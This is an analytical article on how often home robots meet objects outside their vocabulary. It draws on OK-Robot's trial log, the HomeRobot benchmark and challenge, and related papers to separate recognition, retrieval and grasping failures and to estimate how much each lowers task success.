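# How often home robots meet objects and situations they do not recognise: the field evidence

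## What it means for something to lie outside a robot's vocabulary

A home robot is a machine that moves around a home and does physical work there, such as vacuuming, tidying or fetching things. Before it can act on an object, its software has to pick the object out of a camera image and connect it with something that the designers or the training data supplied, usually a name. The robot's *vocabulary* is the set of object kinds and conditions that its perception or safety rules can name. An object or situation is *out-of-vocabulary* when the robot has no name for it. Homes differ, people keep odd things, and no designer has seen more than a few of the homes a product will work in, so every home robot eventually meets something that nobody provided for. How often that happens depends a good deal on what one counts, because people use "the robot didn't recognise it" for several different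 events and "how often" can refer to more than one number.

### Three ways for a robot to represent objects

The oldest design is a fixed list of object classes. Engineers choose the classes, collect labelled pictures of each, and train a network to sort what the camera shows into one of them or into background. Robot vacuums with cameras are a familiar example. iRobot's *Camera, PrecisionVision™, and Obstacle Image Review*, a support page for Roomba owners, lists ten kinds of obstacle, from cords to litter boxes, and the robot puts a temporary keep-out zone around any that it identifies. The page adds that the robot will probably avoid unlisted obstacles too, which is plausible because steering around an object requires only its position and size.

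An *open-vocabulary detector* is a vision model that looks for whatever a text phrase describes, not only a fixed list of classes. It learns from captioned pictures to turn images and phrases into vectors (long lists of numbers), so that a picture of a mug and the word "mug" get similar vectors. To label part of an image, the software compares that part's vector with the vector of each phrase on a list and picks the phrase with the closest vector.

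*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) combines such a detector with a map. Someone films the room with a phone, and the detector searches every frame for a little over 200 names. For each object it finds, the system stores a vector in a three-dimensional grid of 5 cm cells. The system also converts a request such as "blue inhaler" into a vector, and the robot drives to the cell that matches it best. The team ran the system *zero-shot*, meaning in homes and on objects for which the robot got no extra training. An object that is not on the list can still enter the map if the detector boxes it under the name of a similar object or under one of the list's catch-all entries ("object", "container"). A later request may then find it by its vector.

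In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) pointed out that an "open-vocabulary" detector still chooses from a finite list of phrases when it is used. They ran seven detectors on nearly 5,000 photographs, each time removing from the list the names of everything labelled in the picture, so that any detection had to be wrong. The detectors returned between 20 and 300 wrong labels per photograph on average. Many of those had low confidence, but filtering by confidence worked poorly. With the threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct detections, at best about one detection in five was correct. When the team tried a longer list with image classifiers, performance got worse, because each added name is another chance of a false match.

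A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes how these models are usually made, by training a vision-language model further on a large set of robot demonstrations. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes two main families, one that generates movements as a sequence of discrete tokens and one that starts from a noisy stretch of motion and removes the noise over several steps. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent model of this general kind from the company Physical Intelligence.

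A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns images into movements without having to produce a label, so there is no list of known objects to inspect. It still has a vocabulary, but whether something falls within it is a matter of degree. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared one such model, OpenVLA-7B, with the vision-language model it was built from and found that it had lost knowledge in nearly every domain, most of all in traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather. Its knowledge of colour survived. The paper hypothesises that knowledge fades where the robot data contain no examples of it. Knowledge that survives may still not guide the robot's actions. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer two-choice questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures. When the arm chose the wrong picture, simple classifiers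 trained on the models' internal layers could sometimes recover the right answer.

### Why a written safety rule needs names

Take the rule "keep knives away from the child". Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, write household safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, never or eventually. The building blocks are propositions that are true or false at a given moment, such as OvenOn or Nearby(Oven, PaperTowel). In that notation the knife rule could read

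G ¬Nearby(Knife, Child)

where G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". Something has to decide, moment by moment, whether Nearby(Knife, Child) is true. SENTINEL runs in simulation, and the simulator supplies the answer. In a real kitchen the robot's perception must. If perception has filed the knife as a spatula, or has nothing at that spot, the proposition is false and the formula comes out satisfied. No alarm sounds, and the log of a robot that missed the knife looks exactly like the log of a robot in a kitchen without one. A count of rule violations is therefore no measure of how often the rule had nothing to work with.

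OK-Robot's published list of labels includes scissors, a screwdriver and a paper cutter but not a knife, and "person" but not "child". OK-Robot was not built to enforce safety rules, and the list served its purpose, but a rule written with only those labels could not name a knife or a child.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, went further than most in connecting object names to motion. Their system maps a scene with a depth camera and gives each object the nearest name from a standard list of indoor categories. A large language model then uses the names to generate rules, such as not carrying the water above the laptop, keeping the cup upright, and moving slowly near the books, and a control layer corrects the arm's commands to follow them. In a test with a cup of water over a laptop and books, the arm broke the rules 41.9% of the time when the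 filter had only geometric limits, and never when it used the rules based on object names. But the test counted only violations of rules the system had generated itself. If the system had misnamed the laptop, it might have had no rule against carrying water above it, and doing so would not have counted as a violation. The language model was the stronger part of the system. Given the right names, it recovered 99% of the constraints in a test set, though it also proposed many unnecessary ones.

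The collision limits in the same system come from the measured shape of each object, so they apply even to objects that nobody has labelled. A robot with no word for an inhaler can avoid hitting it but cannot treat it as medicine. Asking a general vision-language model to describe the table in free text does not solve this problem, because a further step must then match that text to the words of the rule.

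### One inhaler, six events

Suppose someone asks a robot to bring their asthma inhaler from the living-room table. If the robot misses, mislabels or cannot find the inhaler, or any other object, that is a *recognition failure*, whether or not its vocabulary has a name for the object. The term covers many kinds of failure, which have different remedies.

The robot's list may simply lack the word. This is the out-of-vocabulary case proper, and the only one that adding a name might cure.

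A robot can also miss an object that is in its vocabulary. Its list may include "inhaler", but the detector returns nothing because the inhaler is half hidden behind a fruit bowl in poor light. A second look from another angle might help, but adding more words to the list would not.

The detector may also return a wrong label, such as "toy" or "tube", both of which are on OK-Robot's list. This is often worse for safety than missing the object, because the rest of the software acts on the wrong label. A tidying robot, for example, will put an object labelled "toy" in the toy box. The detector can mislabel an object whether or not the correct name is on the list, so anyone counting these cases has to check the list before attributing the error to the vocabulary.

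The fourth event is a *retrieval failure* caused by the wording of the request, in which the robot searches its stored map for a named object and ends up at the wrong place. An owner might ask for "my puffer", and the robot drives to the bookshelf even though the inhaler is in its map. Liu and colleagues report that "brown bandage roll" failed where "brown medical bandage" worked, and that "grey eye glass box" failed where "grey eyeglass box" worked, a difference of one space. They suggest having the robot confirm the object with the user.

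An object can be new to a robot because its design is unfamiliar or because its whole category is. If a pharmacy changes brands and supplies a flat round inhaler instead of the usual L-shaped one, only the design is new. *HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for fetching and placing household objects, separates the two cases. Its simulated set has 2,535 objects in 129 categories, and 44 of those categories never appear in training. In its real-apartment trials, every object was new to the robot, yet "medicine bottle" counted as a seen category. When a paper reports results on "unseen objects", it may mean new designs or new categories.

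Last, the inhaler may be familiar and correctly named, but the usual action is wrong because its canister is out or a toddler is holding it. Xu tested a mild version of this problem in simulation by filling familiar containers. Coffee, visible to the camera, increased the mass of a white mug from 16.5 g to 186.1 g. Success fell across six models and 23 tasks, and most of the models lifted the heavy object just as they had lifted the light one.

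OK-Robot's trial log includes eight attempts on inhalers or an inhaler box, in two homes. Six succeeded. The other two got through the search of the map but failed at the manipulation stage. They look like *execution failures*, in which the robot identifies the right object but fails to reach, grasp, move or place it, but they could also be recognition failures, because at that stage a second model has to find the object again, by name, in a new image. Eight attempts are far too few to give a rate.

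*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts tests by what the experimenter changes. Its 22 kinds of change include a rephrased instruction, a new colour, a new shape or size, a hidden property such as mass, a different scene and a new object. These match four of the inhaler events reasonably well. The miss and the wrong label have no counterpart, because a robot running a vision-language-action model does not output labels, so an observer cannot directly see either one.

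### Three quantities behind "how often"

The *encounter rate* is how many things a robot meets per hour, per task or per home that it has no ready means of recognising, whether because they are unnamed, of a new design or in a new state. It depends on the home as much as on the robot. Household objects have a *long tail* of many kinds that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of what a robot meets. A related figure, the *unseen share*, is the probability that the next object belongs to a kind the robot has not met before. To help estimate an encounter rate from it, one also needs the number of objects the robot meets per hour or per task.

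A robot may still recognise something outside its vocabulary, as when a detector correctly names an inhaler of a new design. The second quantity is therefore the chance of a recognition failure per encounter. The third is the chance that such a failure leads to a failed task or to harm. Those two outcomes need separate counts because a robot that brings the wrong medicine may do more harm than one that comes back empty-handed.

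Multiplying the three gives the expected number of bad outcomes from unfamiliar things. Familiar things also cause recognition failures, which require a separate calculation. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented robot | Unfamiliar things met per week | Chance that recognition fails | Recognition failures per week | Chance that a failure does harm | Harmful events per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
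| Vacuum | 40 | 50% | 20 | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| Tidying arm | 10 | 20% | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Medicine fetcher | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 |

All three robots do harm about once in ten weeks. The vacuum fails to recognise things a hundred times as often as the medicine fetcher, but most of its failures end with a bump and a change of direction. The number of recognition failures alone is no better a reason to repair the vacuum first than the 50% figure is to repair the medicine fetcher first.

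Published trials mostly report a task success rate, which on its own isn't enough to work out any of the three. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robot completes 80% of its tasks. It might meet two unfamiliar things per task, fail to recognise half of them, and fail the task in a fifth of those cases, which would account for all its failures. Or it might recognise everything and fail because its gripper is weak. Kachaev and colleagues likewise argue that a vision-language-action model's success rate can come from quite different mixtures of perception, knowledge, control and environment. The encounter rate is the hardest of the three to learn from these trials, because in most of them the experimenters choose the objects and so set the rate themselves.

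A success rate limits how much failure can be attributed to unfamiliar objects. If 20% of tasks fail, unfamiliar objects caused at most 20% of tasks to fail. This limit does not cover harm, since a robot can deliver the cup it was sent for and knock an inhaler off the table on the way. To estimate more closely how much failure recognition causes, researchers can review the failures one at a time or run a *perfect-recognition test*, which repeats the tasks with true labels in place of the robot's perception. Yenamandra and colleagues made that comparison in simulation and found that success dropped substantially when a detector replaced the true labels. Even this test measures only the combined effect of the three quantities on the objects in the trial. Separating them requires a log of every recognition error, including those that did not affect the task.

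## Tracing each failure to a stage: OK-Robot in ten New York homes

To learn how much failure comes from recognition, researchers can run a robot through a fixed series of stages and note where each trial stops. Liu and colleagues did this with OK-Robot in early 2024 and published a log of every trial, so anyone can recount their results. They presented the work that July at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, as *Demonstrating OK-Robot*. The system's main parts date from 2021 to 2023, so its success rate is a poor guide to what robots can do now. The log is still useful because it lists what people had in their homes, what the robot was told to fetch, and how each attempt ended.

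### From the phone scan to the drop

OK-Robot runs on a Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a two-fingered gripper. The phone scan records depth as well as colour and takes less than a minute. The detector draws a box around each object that matches its list of names, a second model trims the box to the object's outline, and the depth data place the outlined pixels in three dimensions. Each cell of the map holds an average of the image vectors that fall inside it, with confident detections weighted more heavily. The processing takes under five minutes, and the map does not change afterwards, even if someone moves the furniture.

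For a request with vector q, the system picks the cell c whose stored vector f gives the largest dot product:

best cell = argmax over c of (f_c · q)

The dot product measures how well two vectors agree. The system takes the best match however poor it is, so it returns a location even for an object that is not in the room. If the request includes a landmark, as in "red spray on brown shelf", the system takes the ten best points for the spray and the fifty best for the shelf, then chooses the spray point nearest to any of the shelf points. It then looks for a place to stand within arm's reach of the object, with room for the gripper and clear of obstacles.

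At the object, the robot takes a new picture with its head camera. A grasping model called AnyGrasp proposes grips for everything in view. A segmentation model that accepts text outlines the requested object, and the system discards all grips outside the outline. It ranks the others by

S − θ⁴/10

where S is AnyGrasp's own score and θ is the angle between the grasp's normal and the floor's. The second term favours horizontal grips, which tolerate small calibration errors better. The gripper approaches in steps from 20 cm away, closes and lifts. The system looks up the destination in the map as it did the object, drives there and opens the gripper above it.

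No stage checks the work of the one before it or tries again, and the first error ends the trial.

### Ten homes and 171 requests

In each home the team arbitrarily picked 10 to 20 objects that were already there and would fit in the gripper. They had GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, word the requests, which kept them consistent and free of the experimenters' bias. The team queried the map with every request, set aside the objects it failed to locate, and had the robot attempt the others one after another without resetting the room.

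They then tidied up and repeated the exercise, twice. Tidying meant choosing a subset of objects that were hard to confuse, clearing the clutter around them and generally moving them to places the robot could reach. Liu and colleagues give these results for the three rounds:

| State of the rooms | Success | Failed at finding the object | Failed at manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untidied | 58% | 15% | 25% |
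| Lightly tidied | 71% | 12% | 16% |
| Thoroughly tidied | 82% | 4% | 13% |

The middle type of failure appears in the log as "navigation failure", but "finding failure" is a better name because the robot usually has trouble locating the object rather than driving to it.

People usually quote the success rate in untidied rooms, which was 58.5% before rounding, from 171 trials. The winner of the 2023 HomeRobot challenge succeeded 33% of the time, in a different setting. The log has about 207 more trials from tidied rooms. Success varied widely between homes, from 5 of 17 requests in one to 14 of 17 in another, where the robot found every object. With 171 trials, the 15% rate of failing to find the object has a margin of error of at least five percentage points either way.

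The results improved after tidying partly because the second round left out most of the objects that the robot had failed to find in the first. According to the log, 111 of the 145 objects it had found were used again, but only 8 of the 26 it had not. The team meant to drop ambiguous objects, so this follows from the design, but the fall from 15% to 4% does not measure what an owner would gain by clearing the table. The untidied figures are the ones to use for an ordinary home.

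### How much perfect finding would have helped

OK-Robot failed in 41.5% of trials in untidied rooms, and 15% of all trials failed at the finding stage. That stage therefore accounts for about 36% of the failures (15/41.5).

It does not follow that perfect finding would remove 36% of the failures, because a robot that finds an object may still drop it. If the objects it failed to find would have been as easy to grasp and place as those it did find, perfect finding would have raised success to

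58.5 / (100 − 15) ≈ 69%

The assumption may be a little generous, because an object half buried in clutter is hard to grip as well as hard to see. The only direct evidence comes from eight unfound objects that returned in later rounds. The robot eventually found all eight, and it completed the task with seven of them the first time it found each one. But those rooms were tidier, and eight is a small sample. Even if the robot had found every unfound object and completed the task with it, the overall success rate could not have passed 74%.

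The counts in the log allow the same calculation for each stage. They include 101 successes, although 58.5% of 171 is about 100, but the difference does not matter here.

| Stage | Trials that reached it | Trials that failed there | Failure rate among those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the object | 171 | 26 | 15% |
| Grasping it | 145 | 42 | 29% |
| Placing it | 103 | 2 | 2% |

Perfect grasping would have helped more than perfect finding, raising success to about 83% if we similarly assume that the extra objects would have been as easy to place as the rest.

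The third column of the table depends on the order of the stages. When the robot could not find an object, the team never learned whether it could have grasped it. At a 29% failure rate for grasping, the robot would also have failed to grasp seven or eight of the 26 objects it did not find, but the log records all 26 as finding failures. Suppose the team had tested grasping first, by placing the robot in front of each object, and had then tested finding only for the objects it picked up. With the same components, about 50 trials would have failed at grasping and about 18 at finding. Finding's share of the failures would have been 26% instead of 37% (by the log's counts), although the robot was no better at finding things.

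The failure rate among trials that reached a stage is less sensitive to this, and it is the better number to apply to other robots. It is still biased because the robot only tries to grasp objects that were visible enough to find.

Later work has refined the rules for assigning blame, but a failure at one stage can still hide weaknesses in later ones. When a robot can retry, reviewers also need a rule for errors it corrects itself. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a simulation study in which 81 of 100 attempts failed, reviewers ignored any error that the robot recovered from within its next three replanning attempts and blamed the earliest remaining error. *NovaPlan* (2026) assigns a failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. Both rules give each failure a single cause and leave weaknesses in later stages uncounted. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure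 Attribution* (2026) instead trains a model to assign probabilities to three possible causes, on the grounds that grasping and planning are too closely linked to judge the cause directly. That helps when two stages both ran and either could be at fault, but it can't show whether a grasp that was never attempted would have succeeded.

Swapping components is a check that does not depend on the order. In three lab settings, Liu and colleagues tried two other ways of building the map and several other grasping methods. Their chosen map was only slightly better than the alternatives, but AnyGrasp did almost 50% better, in relative terms, than the next best grasping method. This fits the view that grasping was the larger problem, although all three maps rely on similar image-text vectors and may fail on the same objects. In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) traced the failures of a newer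 modular system to its components and also found that most came from unstable grasps.

The 15% may also undercount recognition failures, because some manipulation failures could have begun with a wrong outline of the object just before the grasp. The log records the stage of each failure but not its cause.

### Why the robot failed to find things

Figures for the causes of failure are available only for all three levels of tidying combined. Liu and colleagues report that 9.3% of trials failed because the map returned the wrong object, 8.0% because the grasping model proposed a difficult pose, and 7.5% because of hardware trouble, such as a camera drifting out of calibration. These percentages are not comparable with the 15% and 25% from untidied rooms, because more than half of the combined trials took place after tidying. Across all levels, 43 of the log's 378 trials, or 11%, were finding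 failures. So in about four in five finding failures, the map returned the wrong object. The rest had some other cause, perhaps that the robot had nowhere suitable to stand near the object.

To illustrate the retrieval failures, Liu and colleagues show six requests that failed and a rewording of each that worked. Two of the pairs, the bandage and the eyeglass box, came up earlier. These are the other four:

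| Request that failed | Request that worked |
|---|---|
| orange soda can | metallic golden beverage can |
| green zandu balm | green zandu balm container |
| McDonalds french fries container | fast-food french fries container |
| red insecticide | red spray on brown shelf |

In every case the object was in the map. The successful wordings tend to describe what a camera sees, such as a golden can or a red spray, more than the object's purpose or maker. But the pattern is loose, and a missing space in "eyeglass" has little to do with appearance. The team attributes most such failures to rooms with several objects that looked alike or had similar meanings.

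All six successful wordings appear in the trial log, and in the untidied rooms the robot found all six objects. It is unclear whether the team tried the failed wordings first and replaced them, or tested them separately afterwards. If the failed wordings came first, the 15% rate of failures to find an object understates how often an owner's first attempt would fail. Counting those six cases as failures would raise the rate to 19%.

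The repeated rounds show little sign that the robot failed to find objects because its vocabulary lacked them. Such failures should recur, because the list of names and the request are the same each time. Of the 111 objects that the robot had found in the first round and met again in the second, it failed to find 13, or 12%. Of the eight that it had not found in the first round, it failed to find one in the second. In 16 of the 17 finding failures over both tidied rounds, the robot had found the same object earlier in response to the same words. Even two of the repaired requests, for the golden can and the eyeglass box, failed one round later.

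The eight returning objects are a selected group, because the team kept those it thought unambiguous. The other comparison does not have this weakness. When a robot finds the black pepper in one round but not in the next, the most likely cause is a change in the object's position or its neighbours, since the robot's vocabulary still includes "pepper". Many of the failures to find an object therefore look like near ties between similar vectors, where a small change in the scene can change which object the robot selects.

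Such ties do more harm because the map must always return something. In *DynaMem*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a room with a blue cup and no red one, where a request for the red cup may send the robot to the blue one. Their follow-up system updates its map as things move, and after choosing a location it runs a detector on the latest picture of that spot. If the detector does not find the object, the system reports "object not found". In three rooms where the team kept moving things around, the robot completed 70% of its tasks, compared with 30% for a system with a fixed map. Most of that gain probably comes from updating the map, but the "not found" report may matter more for measuring recognition because it leaves a record. The original OK-Robot gave no sign when it drove to the wrong object, so a person had to notice.

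### Checking the requests against the detector's list

The log and the list of names allow a rough test of how much the vocabulary mattered. We checked each of the 171 requests in untidied rooms against the list, then compared how often the robot failed to find listed and unlisted objects. The tally below is our own and does not come from Liu and colleagues.

The team derived the list, which has 208 entries, from the ScanNet200 benchmark. *Language-Grounded Indoor 3D Semantic Segmentation in the Wild* (2022) introduced this benchmark, taking its 200 categories from 607 labels in an existing set of indoor scans. Many entries are fixtures that nobody would ask a robot to fetch, such as "doorframe" and "bathroom stall". Others are small items, such as "face wash" and "soy sauce".

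Under the exact rule, a request matches if removing any colours, sizes and locations leaves an entry on the list. "Blue body wash" therefore matches, but "power adapter" does not, although "adapter" is on the list. Singular and plural forms count as the same, and "translucent" counts as a colour. Under the loose rule, a request also matches if any part of it is an entry that correctly describes the object, so "cooking oil bottle" matches "bottle" and "power adapter" matches "adapter". "Shoe brush" does not match "shoe", because a brush is not a shoe. The catch-all entry "object" never counts, since it would match everything.

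| Match between request and list | Requests | Not found | Share not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 46 | 5 | 11% |
| Loose only | 65 | 12 | 18% |
| None | 60 | 9 | 15% |

Under the exact rule, 125 of the 171 requests (73%) had no matching name on the list, and under the loose rule, 60 (35%) had none. Objects outside the vocabulary were common in these homes under either rule.

The unlisted objects were not much harder to find. Under the exact rule, the robot failed to find 17% of the unlisted objects and 11% of the listed ones. Under the loose rule, both rates were 15%. The robot found the objects in 51 of the 60 requests that matched nothing, including a shuttlecock, a wooden owl and a pack of playing cards, presumably because the detector had boxed them under other names.

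The five exact matches it failed to find were a black hat, a white hand sanitizer, a blue bottle, a white hand wash and a brown box. Most of these descriptions could fit several things in a room. The home with the white hand sanitizer also had a green one among the requested objects.

If missing names caused every failure to find an unlisted object, they would explain 9 of the 70 failures in untidied rooms (13%) by the loose rule and 21 (30%) by the exact rule. But some of those objects would have gone unfound anyway, as some listed ones did. Subtracting the failures expected from the listed objects' failure rate leaves none by the loose rule and about seven by the exact rule. The best guess is therefore that gaps in the list caused between none and a tenth of the 70 failures.

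The sample is too small to confirm or rule out that guess. Under either rule, the difference between listed and unlisted objects has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because requests from one home are not independent. The matching also takes judgement, since a rule that let "shirt" match "clothes" and "pretzels" match "food" would leave fewer than 60 requests unmatched. The list is also longer than the 200 categories it derives from, so at least eight of its names came from elsewhere. If the team added names after seeing what people keep at home, the list fits these ten homes better than it would fit others.

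The tally compares only the words in each request with the names on the list. GPT-4V chose the wording, and a vague request can match the list however unusual the object is. "Red bottle" is an exact match whether the bottle holds shampoo or weedkiller. The objects are also not a fair sample of a home's contents, because the team chose things that fit the gripper, and a person (with GPT-4V's help) had already noticed and described each one. The 35% and 73% are therefore shares of requests without a listed name, not encounter rates. They also do not give the unseen share, which needs a different kind of estimate.

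The missing names matter more for safety rules than for fetching, because an owner's request can supply a name that isn't on the list, while a safety rule depends on the list alone. In the first home, the robot twice carried a "small red and white medication" to a chair on request, and both trials are logged as successes. The list includes "inhaler", "multivitamin" and "fish oil" but has no general entry for medication, so a rule against leaving medicines within a child's reach would not have covered this one.

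## Replacing recognition with perfect labels: the HomeRobot challenge and later systems

The perfect-recognition test compares the same robot's success with true labels and with a real detector. The gap is an estimate of how much recognition errors lower its success. Tracing failures to a stage gives less information about this, because it records only where each trial stopped. A simulator can supply true labels automatically because it already stores the identity of every object it draws. On a physical robot, someone would have to label the camera images as the robot moved.

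### One robot, two sources of labels

In the 2023 HomeRobot paper, Yenamandra and colleagues ran this test on a simulated Stretch, the type of robot OK-Robot uses. Each task had the form "move the cup from the chair to the table". The robot started without a map in a home it had never seen, and had 1,250 steps to find the cup, pick it up, find a table and put the cup down. The simulator did not model gripping, so it placed the object in the gripper once the object was in view and within 0.8 m of the robot's hand.

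The detector was Detic, an open-vocabulary model. Its list of phrases contained the benchmark's furniture types and the requested object's name, so that object was always in its vocabulary. The team compared rule-based skills, which follow planned paths and fixed procedures, with neural-network skills learned by trial and error in simulation. The percentages below are shares of all attempts that reached each stage.

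| Stage completed | Rule-based skills, true labels | Rule-based skills, Detic | Learned skills, true labels | Learned skills, Detic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the object | 54.1% | 28.7% | 66.6% | 21.7% |
| Picked it up | 48.5% | 15.2% | 61.1% | 10.2% |
| Found the destination | 31.5% | 5.3% | 50.9% | 6.2% |
| Placed it (overall success) | 5.1% | 0.4% | 14.8% | 0.4% |

Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey (2024), in *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report*, say the detector reduces overall success tenfold. For the learned skills they quote 11.6% and 0.8%, a factor of nearly 15, presumably from another version of the HomeRobot paper. The table gives a factor of 13 for the rule-based skills and 37 for the learned ones. All these ratios divide by a success rate below 1%, so a few lucky episodes can change them a lot, and the evidence supports no more precise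 estimate than "tenfold or more".

The robot with learned skills succeeded about ten times as often with true labels as with Detic, but even with true labels it failed 85% of the time. Perfect recognition would therefore have rescued only about one in seven of the attempts that failed with Detic. For OK-Robot, perfect object finding would have rescued about one in four failed attempts.

The two ways of looking at it differ because the benefit of better recognition depends on the robot's other skills, and vice versa. Perfect labels alone raise the learned robot's success from 0.4% to 14.8%. If recognition failures and other failures are independent, perfect skills with Detic still in place would raise it only to about 3% (0.4/14.8), and reaching 100% would require both. Independence is a simplification, since a more skilful robot would also catch some of its detector's mistakes, but the estimate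 shows why no single share of the failures can be attributed to recognition.

Even with perfect labels, the robot never found the object in a third of attempts with learned skills and in nearly half with rule-based ones, because it got stuck or ran out of steps before it reached the right spot. Counting all of these as recognition failures would overstate how often robots fail to recognise objects.

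New categories also made little difference. With Detic and the learned skills, the robot found 21.5% of objects from categories that appeared in its training data and 20.7% of objects from categories that did not. Yenamandra and colleagues attribute this to Detic, which had learned its categories elsewhere. Since the requested name was also always on the list, the gap between the runs measures how often the robot failed to recognise objects on the list, not how often homes contain objects missing from it.

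The gap probably overstates even that, because true labels include an exact outline of every object at any distance, which even better recognition could not produce from a real camera. The learned skills were also trained on true labels. When training the navigation skills, the team hid half the objects' labels at random, which prepared the robot for missing labels but not for wrong ones. The learned skill that lines the robot up with an object took 26 steps on average with true labels and 101 with Detic. Part of the learned robot's drop in performance therefore comes from giving noisy labels to skills that were rarely trained on them.

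### The 2023 challenge

The HomeRobot team then opened the benchmark to other groups in a competition that drew 61 teams (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes*). The final simulated round had 250 episodes, with homes and object categories that the teams had not seen. Teams submitted their software in a sealed package, and the organisers ran the three best entries on a real Stretch robot in an apartment in Fremont, California. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

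| Entry | Successes in simulation | Successes in the apartment |
|---|---|---|
| UniTeam (winner) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) | 1 of 3 |
| Rulai | 8 of 250 (3.2%) | 0 of 3 |
| KuzHum | 6 of 250 (2.4%) | 0 of 3 |
| Organisers' rule-based baseline | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 1 of 3 |
| Organisers' learned baseline | 0 of 250 | 2 of 3 |

The winner's often-quoted real-world success rate of 33% is one success in three attempts. A robot with a true success rate anywhere between 1% and 91% could plausibly produce that result. The learned baseline succeeded twice, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Three runs each are too few to rank the entries. The results also don't show how the robots would do in other homes, since all the runs took place in one apartment with a plastic cup, a toy animal and a toy lemon. The organisers had also used the same room layouts to develop and test their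 baselines, whereas none of the three finalist teams owned a Stretch.

The sample is small, but it supports two conclusions. Software written entirely in simulation can complete the task on a real robot, and the apartment was easier than the simulator for the learned baseline. The baseline succeeded in 0 of 250 simulated attempts, which implies a true success rate of at most about 1%. At that rate, the chance of two or more successes in three apartment runs would have been below one in a thousand. The organisers regard the simulated results as predictive of the real ones because the winner managed a success, but the baseline that came last in simulation did best in the apartment.

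In simulation, the winner's lead is too large to be luck. The challenge report concludes that perception was still the main bottleneck, and that every team had spent time working around the weaknesses of the available detectors. *UniTeam*, the winners' own account (Melnik, Büttner and colleagues, 2023), also says that the root cause of most failed episodes was that the robot misidentified objects and furniture or failed to recognise them at all. Neither gives a count, so both claims are judgements by people who watched many failures.

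The winning team reported that the baseline software applied one confidence threshold to everything. At the original setting the robot often overlooked small objects, and at a lower setting it mistook more furniture for the destination. The team therefore set a low threshold for objects and a high one for destinations. They also made the robot prefer the destination it had identified most confidently over the nearest one. They told the organisers that wrong destinations could still carry very high confidence, and no threshold removes those errors. Miller and colleagues found the same problem with ordinary photographs.

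In one of the winners' examples, the detector labelled the floor as a table while the robot was carrying a knife. Without a correction, the robot would have put the knife on the floor. The team used the depth camera to discard any "furniture" at floor level. This check works whatever label the detector produces, but it covers only this one mistake.

### Why recognition costs so much in the simulator

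Yenamandra and colleagues had also tried their two baselines in the real apartment before the challenge, with 20 attempts each. Using the same detector, the robot found the object in 70% of attempts, against 22% to 29% in simulation. Here is what stage tracing gives for each setting:

| Setting | Labels | Skills | Attempts that failed | Attempts that never found the object | Share of failures at that stage |
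|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | True | Rule-based | 95% | 46% | 48% |
| Simulation | True | Learned | 85% | 33% | 39% |
| Simulation | Detic | Rule-based | 99.6% | 71% | 72% |
| Simulation | Detic | Learned | 99.6% | 78% | 79% |
| Apartment | Detic | Rule-based | 85% | 30% | 35% |
| Apartment | Detic | Learned | 80% | 30% | 38% |

In the apartment, 35% to 38% of failures came from not finding the object, almost the same as OK-Robot's 36%. Each row has only 16 or 17 failures, so the closeness is partly luck, but these counts would be very unlikely if the true share were as high as in the simulator. Much of the disagreement between the two kinds of evidence therefore comes from the simulated setting.

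One cause is that Detic learned from photographs, while the objects in the simulator are computer graphics. Rulai, the team that came second in simulation, reported that detectors trained on ordinary images produced many false matches there. Kuzma and colleagues, who entered as KuzHum, trained a second detector on 50,000 simulated images and combined it with Detic. Their robot then found the object in 38.4% of attempts, up from 19.8%. They quote 55.7% for true labels, so the increase closed about half the gap. The team had also added a loop that repeated failed pick-ups, which may explain some of the gain.

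The HomeRobot baseline also had a much longer search because it had no scan like OK-Robot's. It has to explore, running its detector on every frame, and a single false match can send it to the wrong place. If each frame had a 0.2% chance of producing such a match (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in 300 frames would be 45%. In the apartment, the robot searched only three rooms, and coming within 1 m of the object counted as finding it, whereas in the simulator it had to come within 0.1 m of a suitable viewpoint.

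Errors then compound, because the task depends on recognition at every stage. The robot needs to keep the object in view as it approaches, then identify the destination, then locate a free surface on it. Dividing each stage's success rate with true labels by its rate with Detic, among attempts that reached the stage, gives these factors for the learned skills:

3.07 × 1.95 × 1.37 × 4.51 ≈ 37

No single stage reduced the success rate by more than a factor of five. Gripping, which caused the most failures for OK-Robot, contributes little here because the simulator does it automatically. In a simulated test of a more realistic grasp, the arm reached the object without a collision only 47% of the time. If the benchmark had required this kind of grasp, success with true labels would have been lower, and recognition errors would have reduced it by fewer percentage points.

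The baseline also ran each skill once, in order, whether or not the previous one had worked. The winning team kept Detic as its detector but added checks and retries, along with new thresholds and better navigation and placing. After a failed pick-up, its robot turned to look again, and went back to searching if that didn't help. Success rose from 0.8% to 10.8%, a thirteenfold gain, which is about as large as the gain from perfect labels for the original rule-based skills. The two comparisons used different episodes, but they suggest that recognition errors reduced success so much partly because the software had no way to check for them.

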